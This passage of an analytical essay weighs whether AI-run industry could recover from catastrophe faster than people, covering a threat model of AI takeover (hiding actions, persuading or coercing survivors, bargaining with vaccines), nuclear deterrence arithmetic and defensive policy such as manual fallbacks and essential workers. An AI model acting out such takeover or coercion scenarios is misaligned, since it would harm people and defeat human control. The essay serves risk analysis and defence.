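- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

An AI that lacked any of these would fail. The last is necessary because the AI would have to find scattered survivors after society had begun to collapse. This is a lower standard than rebuilding industry, since an AI with enough stored fuel and spare drones might pursue survivors for several years without being able to make a single chip. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports RAND's conclusion that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if it had the aim, the access and the authority to make decisions.

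The Existential Risk Observatory, which raises awareness of such risks, replied that RAND had set the wrong test, because a conqueror rarely needs to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after Germany's bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. Once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else. The Observatory also objected that RAND had no reason to assume that a far more intelligent system would limit itself to three known threats.

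The Observatory is right that losing control requires much less than extinction. Clymer's story ends with the AI keeping some survivors alive under glass domes, so the outcome would not count as extinction by RAND's definition. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and backed by an intact industrial state. An AI that had just wrecked the economy it depended on would be in a weaker position to make threats.

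Occupied countries also show that a conqueror doesn't need self-sufficient industry. Most Dutch workers kept working under German rule, and an AI that could frighten or pay enough people would not have to replace them with robots. It would then have good reason to avoid a pandemic that would kill them. Of these threats, rule by coercion depends least on machines recovering faster than people.

### Deterrence between states

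A state could use the same industrial advantage against its rivals. Binder argues that fully automated industry would need no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers, so a small country could have more firepower than a populous country without such industry. If industry doubles every year, a country that starts two years before a rival will have four times the rival's production.

Such a state might not need a war. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth, without acting aggressively. Forethought calculates that if every country's growth were accelerating along the same path, a country would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trading with them. In the paper's online discussion, one commenter argued that even a small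 nation could outgrow the rest with a head start of months or years, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The risk of either might tempt a leading state to use force.

Nuclear deterrence works against force by making retaliation ruinous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable a successful first strike would have to be to make it worth the risk:

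V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike succeeds, I is the fixed cost of launching it, and D is the destruction the attacker suffers if it fails. The larger D is, the larger the prize must be to justify an attack.

The formula has no term for recovery, so applying it to recovery speed is an inference. But a state that recovers sooner loses less output, which would make D smaller. Suppose retaliation destroys 90% of the attacker's industry, and D is the output lost before industry regains its old level. If industry doubles every 30 years, D is about 61 years of normal output. At Clark's rate it is about 15 years, and if industry doubles every year it is only two. If a first strike has a 50% chance of success and uses up one year's output, the smallest prize that would justify it falls from 63 years' output at the slowest rate to 17 at Clark's rate and four at the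 fastest. By this measure, automated industry would greatly weaken deterrence.

However, the calculation leaves out the dead. Factories cannot replace 50 million citizens in three years, and leaders who cared about those citizens, or about their own lives, would still have strong reasons not to attack. The calculation also measures the loss against the prewar level of output, although a fully automated economy never catches up with the path it would have followed without the war. Measured against that path, a fast-growing state loses more output than a slow-growing one. The fast-growing state's leaders could also get ten times as much industry by waiting just over three years.

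AI might undermine deterrence in other ways long before industry can run itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could make it easier to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before they are used, or merely convince leaders that an opponent could destroy theirs. Either would raise π in the formula. It also warns that faster military decisions would leave leaders less time to talk in a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with over 300 participants, calls this loss of decision time the most structurally significant way AI affects nuclear stability, partly because leaders may feel they must act first.

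The most dangerous time might be just before a state's industry became self-sufficient. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will disable a rival's AI project if they think it will lead to a monopoly of power. They might attack a rival's robot factories for the same reason, and their incentive would be strongest while the factories were few and still needed human staff. A state could therefore start a war because it expected its rival to later be able to recover faster from a catastrophe.

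Faster industrial growth could also make such a war worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that nuclear war would be more destructive if a much larger economy had produced a thousand times as many warheads. It also suggests that authoritarian states might expand their industry faster than democracies, because they can hold down consumption and reinvest more.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes more hopeful possibilities. Rapid growth might remove scarcity as a cause of conflict, and AI could help countries check that others keep to arms control agreements. The paper also reports sceptics' view that procurement and production would limit how fast growth could accelerate, however brilliant the ideas behind it. If the sceptics are right, rivals would have longer to negotiate or catch up.

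### How fast recovery could help survivors

The machines that would give an attacker its advantage could also save many lives after a disaster if humans control them. Binder writes that the machines that build drones can also build houses and hospitals. He expects that industry could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation.

For example, suppose an earthquake destroys a million homes. Human builders replacing 100,000 a year would take ten years to rebuild them. If robots can build another 50,000 in the first year and double their output each year, people and robots together would finish before the end of the fourth year. Kobe's experience suggests that residents would also need jobs to return to, but far fewer of them would have to start again in another city.

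Automation could help even more in a pandemic. Factories that needed few staff could keep making the respirators that essential workers would otherwise lack, while most people stayed at home. Automated power stations would protect people from the loss of water and food that follows a blackout.

Devoting half of all output to survivors would slow industrial recovery, but the delay seems small relative to the relief it would allow. At Binder's 20-month doubling time for an economy that reinvests half its output, repairing a 90% loss would take about 5.5 years instead of 3.3.

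The people who controlled the machines after a catastrophe might have different goals from the other survivors. Binder compares a fully automated country to an oil state whose rulers can ignore their citizens because they do not need their taxes or labour. Survivors who needed supplies from working factories would be even more dependent on the people who controlled them. In Clymer's story, the AI offers governments vaccines and disease-resistant crops if they surrender, and Russia accepts. Fast relief would therefore be safest if several independent organisations could provide it.

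### Reducing the danger

Governments could start by measuring how much each essential industry still depends on people. The Federation of American Scientists recommends tracking signs that AI's trajectory is changing, including how far AI has automated its own research. A similar measure for physical industry would record which tasks people still do, how many people can do them, and how long production would last without those workers. Tracking this would show when the robots-first attack in AI 2027 was becoming possible. It would do little to reveal a secret plan like U3's, and publishing the details could help an attacker choose targets.

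Trials could provide some of the data. A plant that needs help once a week on average has about a 1% chance of running for 30 days without any, compared with 92% for a plant that needs help once a year. Inspectors could therefore distinguish between them with a month-long trial, but would learn almost nothing about a furnace lining that people replace every ten years.

Protecting essential workers would speed up human recovery and so narrow the gap with machine recovery. The most useful steps are stockpiling respirators, preparing places where power-station crews can live in isolation, and training more people for jobs that only a few can do. If 100 people rather than 20 could do an essential job, the chance that at least one survived a disaster as severe as the one Clymer describes would rise from 46% to 95%. Protection would also give an AI less reason to attack, because it could not count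 on its opponents' equipment failing for lack of mechanics.

Manual fallbacks would help most if automated systems failed or people could no longer trust them. The Federation of American Scientists warns that relying on automation can erode the expertise people need to notice errors and intervene. Operators would have to practise running the plant by hand, with controls that work when the network is down. In the city example, a manual capacity of 40% would remove the time limit. Manual fallbacks would be expensive, and competing firms would probably not pay for them unless governments required it.

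Spare parts would give people more time and shorten the longest delays. In the earlier example of a storm that destroys 300 large transformers, a reserve of 100 would cut the time to replace them without imports from 15 years to 10 and restore power to the most important places within months. The reserve should be spread over many sites and kept under human control, so that a single attack or faulty control system could not make all of it unavailable.

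A more controversial measure would be to deliberately keep people in a few essential jobs, such as approving the restart of power stations or making certain parts for robots. An AI that attacked people would then disrupt its own supply chain. But depending on people would also slow relief after a pandemic, and a hostile AI might find a way around the workers or force them to cooperate. The measure would be less risky if thousands of people in different countries could do each job.

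Preventing the catastrophe would help regardless of whether people or machines would recover from it faster. In Scientific American, Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and doing more research on AI safety. These measures would be worthwhile even if no AI ever became able to survive without people. He opposes halting AI development as a precaution, because people greatly value its benefits and the risk of extinction is so uncertain.
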